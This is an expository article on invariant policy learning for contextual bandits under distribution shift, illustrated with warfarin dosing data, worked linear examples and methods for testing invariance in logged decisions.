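# Invariant model components for robust decisions under distribution shift, and what purely invariant policies cost

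## Decisions when the relationship between features and reward changes

Distribution shift is a change in the data between the setting where people fit a model and the setting where they use it. When a model chooses actions, such as drug doses or news articles to show, the most damaging shifts change how the observed features relate to the outcome of each action. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have responded in part by looking for invariant components, which are features or combinations of features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across places and times. A decision rule that uses only these components tends to keep working in a new hospital or a new year. But its decisions can be mediocre at any given time, because it ignores information that is currently useful but may not remain so.

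### A dosing problem

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varies a lot from patient to patient. An international consortium collected records on about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents, including each patient's best dose and their demographic, clinical and genetic features. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) treats the dosing decision as a contextual bandit, the standard formal model for repeated choices of this sort.

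In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner sees a new patient's recorded features (the context), picks an action (a low, medium or high dose) and receives a reward. Here the reward is minus the distance between the patient's best dose and the median dose of the chosen bucket. (The published formula omits the minus sign, so it would give worse doses higher rewards.) A policy is a rule that maps the features to an action, or to a probability for each action, and its value is the expected reward from following it. *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023) uses 5,528 of these patients and a coarser reward, which is 0 for the correct bucket and −1 for a wrong one, so a policy's value is minus its error rate. In both versions, the chosen dose doesn't affect which patient arrives next, which makes this a bandit problem rather than full reinforcement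 learning, where actions also change the situations that follow.

The learner sees only the reward of the action it chooses. If a patient does badly on the medium dose, the learner doesn't find out how the low dose would have worked. A learner that always picks the dose that looks best so far may never discover that another is better, so it has to use some rounds to explore actions that look second-best on present evidence. In the warfarin data, the researchers know the best dose, so they can compute all three rewards and then hide two of them, which makes the dataset a convenient test bed.

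Exploration is possible only in online learning, where the learner acts, sees the reward and revises the policy each round. In offline learning, the learner has to produce a new policy from a log of contexts, actions and rewards collected under an earlier policy, ideally with the probability of each action under that policy. If the earlier policy never gave high doses to patients over eighty, the log contains no data on how those patients respond to high doses.

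Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, evaluated online algorithms on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. They went through visits in which the site had shown a random article and kept those where the algorithm chose the same article. Their algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context. This evaluation method is sound if the visits are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, an assumption that fails under distribution shift.

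### What can change, and how a hidden variable does it

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a continent or a month, with its own distribution of the variables. Two environments can differ in their features, as when one hospital's patients are older. They can also differ in the reward given the features, so that a patient in one hospital does well while a patient with an identical record, on the same dose, does badly in the other.

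A change in the features alone is fairly harmless. If the best dose for a 70-year-old with a given record is the same everywhere, a policy that picks the best dose for each kind of patient remains optimal however many patients are 70, though its average reward changes. The change can still hurt a learner with little data or too simple a model, since its fit will be good mainly for patients like those in the training data. A change in the reward given the features is worse, because it can change the best action for a given patient.

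Where would such a change come from? One might suspect that the biology has to differ. It does not, and the framework of Saengkyongam and colleagues shows why. They let the environment alter how the features and any hidden variables arise, but never the function that turns features, hidden variables and action into reward. Rewards can shift all the same. Here is their linear example, slightly simplified. There are two actions, a hidden variable U, and two observed features, X₁ and X₂:

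X₁ = γ·U + noise

R = β·X₂ + U + noise under action 0

R = β·X₂ − U + noise under action 1

Action 0 is right when U is positive. The learner cannot see U but can use X₁ to estimate it. The relationship between X₁ and U depends on a number γ, which varies by environment. Let γ = 1 in the training environment, and let U and the noise in X₁ be standard normal. The average of U given X₁ = x is then x/2, so a sensible learner picks action 0 whenever X₁ is positive. This policy's average reward is about 0.56 higher per round than that of ignoring X₁. In an environment with γ = −1, the average of U given X₁ = x is −x/2, and the same policy's average reward is about 0.56 *lower* per round than that of ignoring X₁. The relationship between X₁ and U has reversed, while the reward mechanism is unchanged. In the medical version, U represents unrecorded genetic factors, and the environment is the continent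 (or a proxy for it).

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every relevant variable is observed. A learner can then pool the data from all environments, optimise over all the features as usual, and get the policy with the best worst-case performance, without using invariance or causality. The proof also assumes that every combination of feature values is possible in every environment, so the learner never has to extrapolate. Within this framework, the case for invariance therefore depends on there being hidden variables, which seems very likely in medicine.

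The framework does not cover cases where the mechanism itself changes, as when readers tire of a topic or a manufacturer reformulates a drug. A more permissive model covers these cases as well.

### The linear reward model

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, assume that the reward in round t is

R_t = x(c_t, a_t)·θ_t + ε_t

Here c_t is the context, a_t is the action, and x(c_t, a_t) is a list of p numbers that the learner can compute from the two. The coefficient vector θ_t holds p unknown numbers, one for each entry. The dot means multiply matching entries and add the results, and ε_t is noise with mean zero. θ_t has a subscript because the coefficients may change from round to round, for any reason.

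The hidden-variable example is a case of this model. Let the list be (X₁, X₂) under action 0 and (−X₁, X₂) under action 1. The coefficients are then (½, β) in the training environment and (−½, β) in the other, so only the first changes. In real problems, the recorded features will rarely divide so neatly into those with changing coefficients and those with fixed ones, but it is a weaker assumption that combinations of them do.

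The learner usually estimates the coefficients by least squares, choosing the vector that minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed rewards. In practice, people add a small penalty on large coefficients, λ times the vector's squared length, so that the solution is well defined even with very few observations.

Noise in the rewards leaks into every coefficient. In the textbook case of a constant θ, with n observations, uncorrelated features of mean zero and variance one, and noise of variance σ², each estimated coefficient has a variance of about σ²/n. There are p of them, so the expected squared error of the whole vector is about

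p·σ²/n

Halving the number of rounds or doubling the number of coefficients doubles the error. Estimating 10 coefficients from 1,000 rounds gives an error of 0.01σ², while estimating 100 coefficients from 200 rounds gives 0.5σ², which is fifty times as large.

The warfarin data illustrate how long relearning from scratch can take. They have 93 features, or 279 coefficients if each of the three doses has its own set. In the experiment in *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018), a bandit using plain least squares needed about 220 patients before it dosed better than the physicians had. OFUL, a least-squares method with a more sophisticated exploration strategy, needed about 180. Two methods that push most coefficients to zero needed about 90 and 40. The algorithms differ in more than the number of coefficients they effectively estimate,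 so this comparison is an illustration, not a controlled test. On these numbers, plain least squares would never outperform the physicians at a clinic where the relationship changes every 200 patients and the algorithm starts from scratch each time.

### Two standards that can disagree

There is more than one way to score a policy once environments differ. The worst-case value of a policy π is its expected reward in the environment where that reward is lowest:

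V(π) = min over environments e of E[R | policy π, environment e]

Saengkyongam and colleagues maximise this quantity, and the minimum runs over all the environments that might occur, including ones absent from the training data.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action at each round and adds up the shortfall over T rounds:

Reg_T = E[ Σ (reward of a*_t − reward of a_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

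where a*_t is the action that maximises x(c_t, a)·θ_t. The benchmark moves when θ_t moves, which is why the regret is "dynamic". Lazzaretto and colleagues minimise this one.

The two can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders. The table below shows an example with invented rewards. The steady policy is invariant, meaning that it uses only features whose relationship to the reward is the same in every hospital. The full policy uses every feature and was trained on data from hospitals A and B.

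| | Best action every round | Steady policy | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, reward per patient | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Hospital B, reward per patient | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Hospital C, reward per patient | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Worst-case value | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Dynamic regret, 100 patients in each | 0 | 800 | 600 |

The steady policy has the better worst-case value, 5 against 2. The full policy has lower dynamic regret because it gains more in A and B than it loses in C, but this ranking depends on how long each environment lasts. With 200 patients in hospital C instead of 100, the steady policy has the lower regret, 1,000 against 1,100. Worst-case value does not depend on duration, so hospital C counts the same even if it is a one-in-a-thousand event. This is appropriate when a single bad stretch is intolerable, but rather wasteful otherwise.

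Worst-case value also depends only on the reward a policy earns, not on how far that reward falls short of the best achievable. If we add a hospital D with patients so ill that even the best dosing earns 1, and both policies earn 1 there too, then both have a worst-case value of 1. The measure no longer distinguishes them, even though the full policy is still terrible in C.

### Acting under uncertainty, and what to do with old data

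The best-known way to learn online in the linear model is LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound method that Li and colleagues introduced for the news problem. It scores each available action by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, then takes the action with the highest score. The score of an action with feature list x is x·θ̂ + α√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate, V is the matrix that accumulates the features of past choices, and α sets the weight on uncertainty. The bonus is large for feature directions the learner has rarely tried and shrinks as observations accumulate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, analysed a close relative that keeps a confidence set for the whole coefficient vector and acts on the most favourable vector inside it. They prove that if θ never changes, the regret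 over T rounds with p coefficients is at most of order p√T, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound roughly doubles when p doubles or T quadruples. One factor of √p comes from the width of the confidence set, and another from the number of directions the learner has to explore. A lower bound from 2008 by Dani and co-authors has the same order, so no method can do much better in general.

All of this assumes that θ is constant. The matrix V grows with every observation, however old. If the coefficients have changed over that time, the confidence set shrinks around a mix of outdated values, and the learner becomes confident in a wrong estimate. The exploration bonus also shrinks, just when exploring would help.

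One remedy is to drop or down-weight old observations, as the forgetting methods do. This keeps the estimate current, but all p coefficients must then be estimated from a short stretch of data, as in the 200-patient clinic. Lazzaretto and colleagues observe that the time horizon tends to dominate the regret bounds in a stationary problem, while under change the usable horizons are short and p matters more. The opposite remedy is to keep the whole history but use it only to estimate the relationships that never changed. Data are then plentiful and the policy generalizes well, but Lazzaretto and colleagues note that it can be suboptimal at specific times because it ignores the current information in the features whose relationship with reward changes.

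Another option is to estimate the fixed part of θ_t from the long record and use the few recent rounds to estimate the part that changes. If θ_t has 10 coefficients but changes along only 3 directions, 3 numbers have to be estimated from the recent data instead of 10. Whether this beats the two simpler remedies depends on how much of θ_t is fixed, how well the old data can reveal which part that is, and how fast the rest changes. It also depends on whether the goal is to do well at the worst hospital or in the running total.

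## Why an invariant policy can have the best worst-case reward

A policy's worst environment may be one the learner has never seen, and no method can guarantee anything about unseen environments without some assumption about how they differ from the seen ones. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the reward mechanism never changes, and prove that if the environments vary enough, no policy has a better worst-case value than the best invariant policy. The result depends heavily on how much variation counts as enough.

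### What environments can change

They describe each round with four assignments:

U = s_e(X, U, noise)

X = h_e(X, U, noise)

A ~ π(X)

R = f(X, U, A, noise)

X is the list of observed features and U the list of hidden variables. Both lists also appear on the right because one feature can influence another, as age influences weight, though no variable may influence itself through a loop. In the third line, the policy π picks the action A, possibly at random, after seeing X. The subscript e marks what varies by environment, such as the calibration of a blood test or the genes of the local population. The reward function f has no subscript because it is the same in every environment.

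Another assumption, in the third line, is that the action depends only on recorded features. A log of doctors' decisions would violate this, because doctors often choose doses partly on impressions they never write down. A hidden variable would then influence both the dose and the outcome, creating a correlation between them that is not an effect of the dose. Statisticians call this confounding. Saengkyongam and colleagues allow confounding between the features and the reward, but not between the action and the reward. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies contextual bandits with both differing domains and unmeasured confounding.

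### Which sets of features are invariant

A set of features S is invariant if, given a patient's values on S, knowing the hospital doesn't improve the prediction of the reward when the policy also uses only S. The condition on the policy matters because a policy that uses other features can make an invariant set appear not to be invariant. Suppose X₂ has a stable relationship to the reward, X₁ does not, and the policy uses both to set the dose. The hospital affects X₁, X₁ affects the dose, and the dose affects the reward, so patients with the same X₂ have different average rewards in different hospitals. This makes it harder to find invariant features in logged decisions, because the earlier policy may have used any of the features.

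The formal definition uses a graph. Draw a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Add a node e for the environment, with an arrow into every variable whose assignment varies. Of the arrows from features to the action, keep only those that start in S. The set S is invariant if it blocks every path between e and R, according to the usual rules for causal graphs (d-separation):

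- Conditioning on a variable, which means holding it at a known value, blocks a path that runs through it as a chain (→ X →) or as a common cause (← X →).
- A variable where two arrows meet (→ X ←) blocks the path by default. Conditioning on it, or on anything downstream of it, opens the path.

In the linear example with one hidden variable, the environment changes the mean of X₂ and the relationship between X₁ and U. Apart from paths through the action, two paths connect the environment to the reward: e → X₂ → R and e → X₁ ← U → R. Conditioning on X₂ blocks the first path, and the second is blocked as long as we don't condition on X₁, so {X₂} is invariant. Conditioning on X₁ as well opens the second path. Because the relationship between X₁ and U can reverse, knowing the hospital then helps to infer U from X₁, and so to predict the reward.

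No invariant set can contain X₁. Nor can it contain any feature that the environment alters directly and that shares a hidden cause with the reward, or anything downstream of such a feature. We call these "unstable features".

An invariant feature does not have to cause the reward. Suppose U also influences a third feature, X₃, through a mechanism that the environment leaves alone, such as a lab test that every hospital performs identically. Like X₁, X₃ is only a proxy for U, but {X₂, X₃} is invariant. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) prove a related result for prediction in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. They study an invariant set called the stable blanket, which contains the direct causes of an outcome, the effects of the outcome that the environment can't influence, and the other causes of those effects. The stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes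 alone in every environment. So people who equate invariance with causation and discard every non-causal feature may lose accuracy without gaining robustness.

### From stable rewards to the best invariant policy

The basic result about an invariant set S is that, for any policy that uses only S, the average reward among patients with the same values on S is equal in all environments:

E[R | X_S = x, policy π, environment e] does not depend on e.

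The policy's reward can still differ between hospitals because their mix of patients differs. But for each kind of patient, the actions rank the same everywhere. A policy that picks the top-ranked action for every kind of patient is therefore the best policy on S in every environment, and the learner can find it from the observed environments alone. This again requires that every kind of patient can occur in every environment, so that none first appears after training.

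When there are several invariant sets, the goal is to find the best policy over all of them. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that if every hidden variable directly affects the reward, the best invariant policy in the observed environments is again the best in all environments. In that case, one invariant set contains all the others, and using more features can't hurt a policy that picks the best action given those features.

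Their counterexample, in which this does not hold, has four features and two hidden variables that affect the features but not the reward. Features 1 and 4 form an invariant set, as do features 2 and 3, but no set of three or more features is invariant. One pair may be more informative in the training hospitals and the other in the next hospital, so we cannot tell from the training data which pair to use.

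Even then, a weaker guarantee holds. In every environment, the best invariant policy earns at least as much as the best fixed action chosen with hindsight for that environment. A fixed action, such as giving everyone the medium dose, uses no features, so it counts as a policy on S whatever S is, and the best policy on S can't do worse. This guarantee is modest, but policies that use unstable features can earn less than the best fixed action.

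### The linear example in numbers

Saengkyongam and colleagues give no reward figures for their example, so all the figures here are original calculations. Let U, X₂ and the noise in X₁ be independent and standard normal, and let

X₁ = c·U + noise

The number c is the γ of the earlier, simplified version, and only c varies by environment. The reward is X₂ + U under one action and −(X₂ + U) under the other, plus noise that averages to zero. X₂ is now useful for choosing the action, which it was not in the simplified version. A learner that always takes the same action earns 0 on average.

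The invariant policy goes by the sign of X₂. It earns the average of |X₂|, which is √(2/π) or about 0.798, whatever c is. The frozen policy learned from data with c = 1, where the average of U given X₁ is X₁/2. It goes by the sign of X₂ + X₁/2, and nobody updates it when c changes. Its average reward is

√(2/π) · (1 + c/2) / √(5/4 + c²/4)

The informed policy knows the current c and uses both features optimally.

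| Average reward per round | c = 1 | c = 0 | c = −1 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant policy | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Frozen policy | 0.977 | 0.714 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Informed policy | 0.977 | 0.798 | 0.977 | 0.798 |

At c = 0, X₁ is pure noise, and the frozen policy loses a little reward by giving it weight. At c = −1, X₁ is as informative as in training but with the opposite sign, so the frozen policy loses much more. Below c = −2, its average reward is negative, which is worse than always taking the same action.

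The informed policy has the same worst-case value as the invariant one. Knowing c adds 0.179 to the reward per round when c = 1 or c = −1, but adds nothing when c = 0, because X₁ then contains no useful information.

The frozen policy can still have the higher average reward. Suppose c is −1 for some fraction of the time and 1 otherwise. The frozen policy's average falls below the invariant policy's only when that fraction exceeds about 27.5%. Someone who cares about total reward and expects the relationship to be reversed in one year out of five should prefer the frozen policy, which averages about 0.847, compared with about 0.798 for the invariant policy.

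The invariant policy would also do much better with a stable proxy for U, so the reward lost to invariance depends on which other variables are recorded. If every hospital recorded X₃ = U + noise, again with standard normal noise, an invariant policy on X₂ and X₃ would earn 0.977 for every c.

### Why no other policy has a better worst case

The guarantees so far compare invariant policies only with each other and with fixed actions. The strongest theorem compares them with all policies, including those that use the unstable features. It assumes that every hidden variable directly affects the reward. It also assumes that for each environment e, the set of environments contains another, e′, with the same distribution of observed features, in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables. Saengkyongam and colleagues call e′ a confounding-removing environment.

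In the linear example, setting c = 0 removes the confounding but also lowers the variance of X₁ from 2, its value at c = 1, to 1. For the feature distributions to match, the noise in X₁ must have variance 2 when c = 0, so the environment must be able to change the noise as well as c.

The proof is short. Let π* be the best invariant policy and π any policy whatever. For each environment e with its partner e′,

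V(π) ≤ E[R | π, e′] ≤ E[R | π*, e′] = E[R | π*, e]

The first inequality holds because a policy's worst-case value can't exceed its reward in any one environment. The second holds because the unstable features provide no useful information in e′, and π* already makes the best use of the other features. The equality holds because π* earns the same reward for each kind of patient in every environment, and e and e′ have the same mix of patients. Let e be the environment where π* does worst. The right-hand side is then V(π*), so V(π) ≤ V(π*).

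Any policy that exploits X₁ might be deployed in a hospital where the recorded features have the same distribution as before but X₁ is useless for making decisions. No one could detect this change from the recorded features alone.

An example with two hospitals shows why the feature distributions must match. In hospital A, c = 0 and X₂ has a standard deviation of 3. In hospital B, c = 1 and X₂ has a standard deviation of 1, as before. The invariant policy earns 2.394 in A and 0.798 in B, and the frozen policy earns 2.361 in A and 0.977 in B. Hospital A has no confounding, but choosing well there is so easy that ignoring X₁ gains almost nothing. Both policies earn least in B, so the frozen policy has the higher worst-case reward. This happens because there is no unconfounded hospital with the same feature distribution as B.

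Prediction needs a weaker condition. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies outcomes that are the sum of a function of the features (the causal function) and a term that depends on hidden variables and noise. It shows that the causal function has the lowest worst-case squared error if at least one possible environment removes the confounding. The causal function's squared error is the variance of the hidden term, which is the same in every environment, whereas a policy's reward depends on the mix of patients. But the proof above uses only the partner of the environment where π* does worst, so the published condition is stronger than necessary.

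The invariant policy can be worst-case optimal even when no environment removes the confounding. Suppose c can only be 1 or −1. X₁ is then informative in both environments, but it has the same distribution in each, and its relationship to U in one cancels its relationship to U in the other. The average of any policy's two rewards is therefore at most 0.798, so the lower reward is also at most 0.798, which makes the invariant policy worst-case optimal.

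### When the environments vary too little

The frozen policy beats the invariant one whenever c is above ¼. If c varies between ½ and 2, the frozen policy earns at least 0.871 and beats the invariant policy in every environment, including the worst. The relationship between X₁ and U changes across this range, so X₁ is unstable by definition, but it remains useful throughout. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) contains the corresponding theorem for prediction. A predictor invariant to a spurious attribute is not worst-case optimal in general, because it drops information that may be useful in every domain.

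To exploit this, the learner has to know the range of possible environments. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor with the best worst-case error over an assumed range is at least as good as the causal function if the true range lies inside the assumed one, but can be worse if the true range extends beyond it. They also show that, even in the worst environment, the mean squared difference between the causal function and any better predictor is at most four times the variance of the hidden term. So if hidden variables and noise contribute little variance, a better predictor will be much like the causal function. For linear predictors, the causal function is the unique best choice if the environments can make the features vary without limit in every direction, since any wrong coefficient then makes the worst-case error unlimited.

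*Robust Offline Policy Learning with Observational Data from Multiple Sources* (2024) seeks good worst-case reward without invariance. Because a policy trained on pooled data may fail in individual sources, its algorithm searches for one that does well in all of them. This is sensible when future environments resemble the observed sources, but it can't replace invariance when they don't. If the sources had c = 1 and c = ½, the policy with the best worst-case reward over the two would use X₁ and earn at least 0.871 in each. By the cancelling argument above, it would earn at most 0.725 at c = −1.

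A subtler failure involves features downstream of the unstable ones. Saengkyongam and colleagues state that their condition holds if the environments include arbitrary interventions on the features they affect. This claim seems slightly too broad, because an unstable feature may influence a second feature that U also influences directly, and no intervention on the unstable feature removes U's direct influence on the second.

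Kühne and colleagues give an example of this kind for prediction. The outcome Y is a fair coin toss, and the environment controls how a feature X₂ arises. Another feature, X₁, always equals Y when X₂ = 0 and differs from Y with probability p when X₂ = 1. Neither feature is invariant, so the invariant predictor always predicts one half, with a mean squared error of 0.25. But X₁ remains a good copy of Y whatever the environment does to X₂, and a predictor that uses both features has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. An invariant policy can do worse than a non-invariant one for the same reason. Suppose the hidden variable, which takes the place of Y, is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward equals this variable under one action and its negative under the other. With p = 0.1, choosing the action that matches X₁ gives an expected reward of at least 0.8 in every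 environment, while the invariant policy's expected reward is 0.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) studies predictors that treat the unstable variables as if someone had set them from outside. It shows that, for some distributions, adding a stable feature to such a predictor increases the worst-case error. It also gives a graphical condition under which using all the stable features is optimal.

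Whether real environments vary enough is hard to say, because the condition covers environments nobody has observed. The condition is most plausible when someone picks the environment in response to the decision rule. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that bases its prices on a car's safety features and colour. If red cars cost more to insure, some drivers will choose another colour without becoming any safer, which will change the correlation between colour and claims. Hospitals have no such motive, so in medicine, justifying the condition requires knowing why an unstable feature correlates with the hidden variable and what could break the correlation.

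### When the observed features are enough

Pooling the data and using every feature is optimal when nothing relevant is hidden. It is also optimal under the weaker condition that the environment is irrelevant to the reward given all the observed features. A hidden variable that adds the same unpredictable variation in every hospital therefore does no harm.

Under this condition, the full set of features is invariant, so no feature has to be left out. The resulting policy is optimal in each environment, which is a stronger property than having the best worst-case reward. In principle, data from a single environment would be enough to find it. Measuring the hidden variable, where possible, is therefore better than using a policy that is robust to it. In the linear example, a hospital that recorded U could base its decisions on the sign of X₂ + U and earn 1.128 for every c, without needing X₁.

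### Evidence from a simulation and a light tunnel

Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated the linear example with three actions. They drew the reward coefficients from a standard normal distribution, and drew c and the mean of X₂ for each environment from a normal distribution with variance 4. The learner had 10,000 logged observations from either two or six training environments. It estimated the reward of each action by weighted least squares and chose the action with the highest estimate. One policy used only X₂ and the other used both features. In this "oracle" experiment, the researchers specified which set was invariant.

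They tested both policies in many unseen environments and computed each policy's regret relative to the best policy for that environment. They then plotted regret against how far the environment's c and mean of X₂ were from their training averages. With both two and six training environments, the invariant policy's worst regret stayed below a ceiling, while the other policy's did not. The difference could be large in environments far from the training ones.

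The ceiling exists because the invariant policy can miss at most what knowing U would add, and that amount is limited however far c moves. The other policy has no such limit, because a large X₁ can push it to the wrong action even when X₂ makes the right one obvious. The simulated data come from the model that the theorem assumes, so the experiment doesn't show whether hospitals behave like this. The experiment also measures regret, whereas the theorem is about worst-case reward.

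Kühne and colleagues tested prediction, though not decisions, on a physical device. The device is a tunnel with an adjustable light source and with infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. They predicted a yes-or-no quantity derived from the first infrared sensor. An opponent who could query the predictor then chose among up to 49 environments, which differed in interventions on the third pair of sensors, to make the average prediction as low as possible. The opponent strongly influenced only the predictor that used all the variables, and that predictor had the largest error when the opponent had many environments to choose from. Another method used three training environments to select features for invariance and predictive power, and it kept the light settings and the second pair of sensors. It tied for the lowest error with a predictor given those features in advance, once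 the opponent could choose from about five or more environments.

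## Finding invariant features in logged decisions

In the oracle experiment, the researchers told the learner which features were invariant, but a real learner has to find them in a log of past decisions. The basic method comes from prediction, a simpler case because it involves no actions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) compares environments to find the direct causes of an outcome.

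### Invariant causal prediction

An outcome's relationship to its full set of direct causes stays the same when the environment changes other variables, as long as it leaves the outcome's own mechanism alone. In the linear version, there is a set of features S* such that

Y = μ + γ·X_S* + noise

in every environment, with the same μ, the same γ and the same noise distribution, and with noise that is independent of the features in S*. The method, invariant causal prediction, tests for each subset of the features whether a model of this form fits all the environments. It then outputs the features that appear in every subset the test did not reject.

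Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the test rejects the empty set. The difference is no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only that gene passes. The output is either YPL273W or nothing, depending on whether a set without it also passes.

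With probability at least 1 − α, the intersection of the accepted sets contains no false causes. A test at level α wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, and if S* passes, the intersection lies inside S*, whatever happens in the other tests. The method therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets. However, the output may well be empty. With only one environment, there are no differences to detect, so even the empty set is invariant, which makes the intersection empty.

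One version of the test fits a regression to all environments but one and checks its predictions in the one left out. A faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals (observed minus predicted outcomes) across environments. Neither requires knowing what makes the environments differ, but the analyst must not define the environments by the outcome or by anything the outcome influences. If the analyst grouped patients by how well they recovered, for example, even the true causes of recovery would appear unstable.

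### Why logged decisions break the test

Suppose two hospitals treat patients who all have the same X₂. In both hospitals, the high dose gives these patients an average reward of 6 and the low dose gives 4, so {X₂} is invariant. The patients also differ in a blood marker, which for now is related to the reward only through the dose. The marker is raised in 80% of patients in hospital A and 20% in hospital B. The logging policy, which produced the log, gave the high dose to 75% of patients with a raised marker and 25% of the others.

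As a result, 65% of the patients in A and 35% in B got the high dose, and the average logged reward is 5.3 in A and 4.7 in B. With enough data, the plain test would reject {X₂}, even though the hospitals differ only in how often they gave each dose.

Comparing only patients on the same dose would solve the problem here, but it fails if the marker, like X₁ in the linear example, is a proxy for a hidden variable U and its relationship to U varies by hospital. The dose depends on the marker, so conditioning on the dose opens the path e → X₁ ← U → R. Patients on the high dose would then tend to have high U in one hospital and low U in the other, so their rewards would differ between the hospitals.

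In the linear example, a plain test that could detect every kind of change would eventually reject all four subsets of {X₁, X₂}. It would reject {X₂} because of the logging policy, and the other three because they aren't invariant. The learner would wrongly conclude that no subset is invariant.

### Reweighting the log

A set S only has to be invariant under policies that use nothing but S. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that checking invariance under one such policy, the test policy, is enough. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out coincidences where two effects cancel exactly and make an unstable set look invariant.

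The log doesn't contain data from the test policy, so they imitate such data with a method from Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*. Each record gets the weight

π_test(action | features in S) / π_log(action | all features)

Here are the weights for three invented records from the two-hospital example, with a test policy that tosses a fair coin:

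| Record | Marker | Dose given | π_log | π_test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised | High | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Raised | Low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Normal | High | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

Records 2 and 3 get more weight because the logging policy rarely made those decisions. The method then draws a smaller sample of distinct records from each hospital, with probability proportional to the product of the records' weights. For samples of two from these three records, the products are 1.33 for records 1 and 2, 1.33 for records 1 and 3, and 4 for records 2 and 3, so the probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60%. When the whole log is weighted this way, high-dose patients make up half of each hospital's patients, and the average reward becomes 5 in both hospitals.

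Weighting the records works for averages of single records, but many tests, such as those based on ranks, need an actual sample because they use it as a whole. The sampled records have to be distinct because duplicates affect some tests. The sample also has to be small, since drawing every record once would return the original log.

Thams and colleagues prove that the rate of false rejections approaches its intended level as the log grows, under two conditions. First, the sample must grow more slowly than the square root of the log's size, which they show is necessary under any resampling scheme. Second, the squared weights must have a finite average, which holds if the logging policy gives every action some minimum probability. A strict treatment rule violates this minimum because some doses never occur for some patients. If the logging probabilities are unknown, the analyst can estimate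 them, and the guarantee still holds if the estimates are good enough.

The square-root condition may leave much of the log unused in any one test. It concerns growth rates, so it doesn't set a sample size for any particular log, but the square root of 81,000 is only about 285.

### Testing the residuals

Saengkyongam and colleagues pool the resampled records from all environments, regress the reward on the features in S, and group the residuals by environment. In their experiments, they use the Kruskal–Wallis test, which is based on ranks, to check whether the average level of the residuals differs between environments. They discard S if the test detects a difference.

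They propose two ways to choose the test policy. The simpler one uses a separate test policy for each action, which always takes that action, and corrects for the number of tests. Because it looks at each action alone, it can detect an environment that raises the reward of one dose and lowers that of another, even if the two changes might cancel out under a mixed policy. The other searches for the policy on S that makes non-invariance easiest to detect. It searches on one half of the data and runs the final test on the other, since using the same data for both would produce too many false rejections.

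The choice can determine whether a test works at all. In the linear example, the relationship between X₁ and U reverses between c = 1 and c = −1. Suppose the learner has equal amounts of data from both environments, and the test policy always takes the first action. The positive and negative relationships cancel in the pooled regression, so X₁ gets a coefficient of zero. The residual is then U plus noise in both environments, so no comparison of residuals can reject {X₁, X₂}, however large the log. A test policy that chooses actions by the sign of X₁ exposes the reversal, because its average reward is positive when c = 1 and negative when c = −1. The slower test of Peters and colleagues would also detect it, since a regression fitted in one environment predicts badly in the other.

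### From accepted sets to a policy

For each set that passes, the algorithm fits a policy by weighted least squares, as in the oracle experiment, weighting each record by 1/π_log to undo the influence of the logging policy. It then estimates each policy's expected reward and returns the one with the highest estimate, or nothing if no set passes.

This differs from taking the intersection, which would drop X₃ if {X₂} and {X₂, X₃} both passed. A policy learner should keep X₃ because it is a stable proxy for U and improves the learner's decisions.

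Wrongly accepting a set is also more harmful in policy learning than in invariant causal prediction. In invariant causal prediction, the intersection can only shrink, so the output becomes less informative but no less reliable. The policy learner, however, may well deploy a policy based on the wrongly accepted set. It picks the accepted set with the highest estimated reward in the training environments, and that is often a set with an unstable feature, because the feature was useful there. The level α limits how often the test rejects an invariant set, but not how often it accepts an unstable one, which is the error that matters most here.

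### How often the test accepts the right set

Saengkyongam and colleagues measured both kinds of error by simulating the linear example with three actions and a logging policy that used both features. They generated logs totaling 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000 records across all environments, and repeated the experiment 500 times. In each run they tested the empty set, {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}, of which only {X₂} is invariant.

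The test accepted {X₂} at a high rate throughout. With fewer environments, the rate was above the intended 95%, which they attribute to having to estimate the expected reward given the features. When they supplied the true expectation, the rate matched the intended level. The test accepted the three other sets gradually less often as the logs grew. For the same total number of records, it rejected them more often when there were more environments.

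Unstable feature sets passed more often in the smaller logs because problems are harder to detect with less data. Acceptance means only that the test found no problem in the available data.

### The warfarin study

The warfarin records don't include the continent where each patient lived, so Saengkyongam and colleagues sorted the 21 research groups into four clusters by the racial mix of their patients. They used these clusters, which they believe roughly match continents, as the environments. They kept the ten features that best predicted a patient's ideal dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. In practice, a learner couldn't select features this way, because it wouldn't have the ideal doses.

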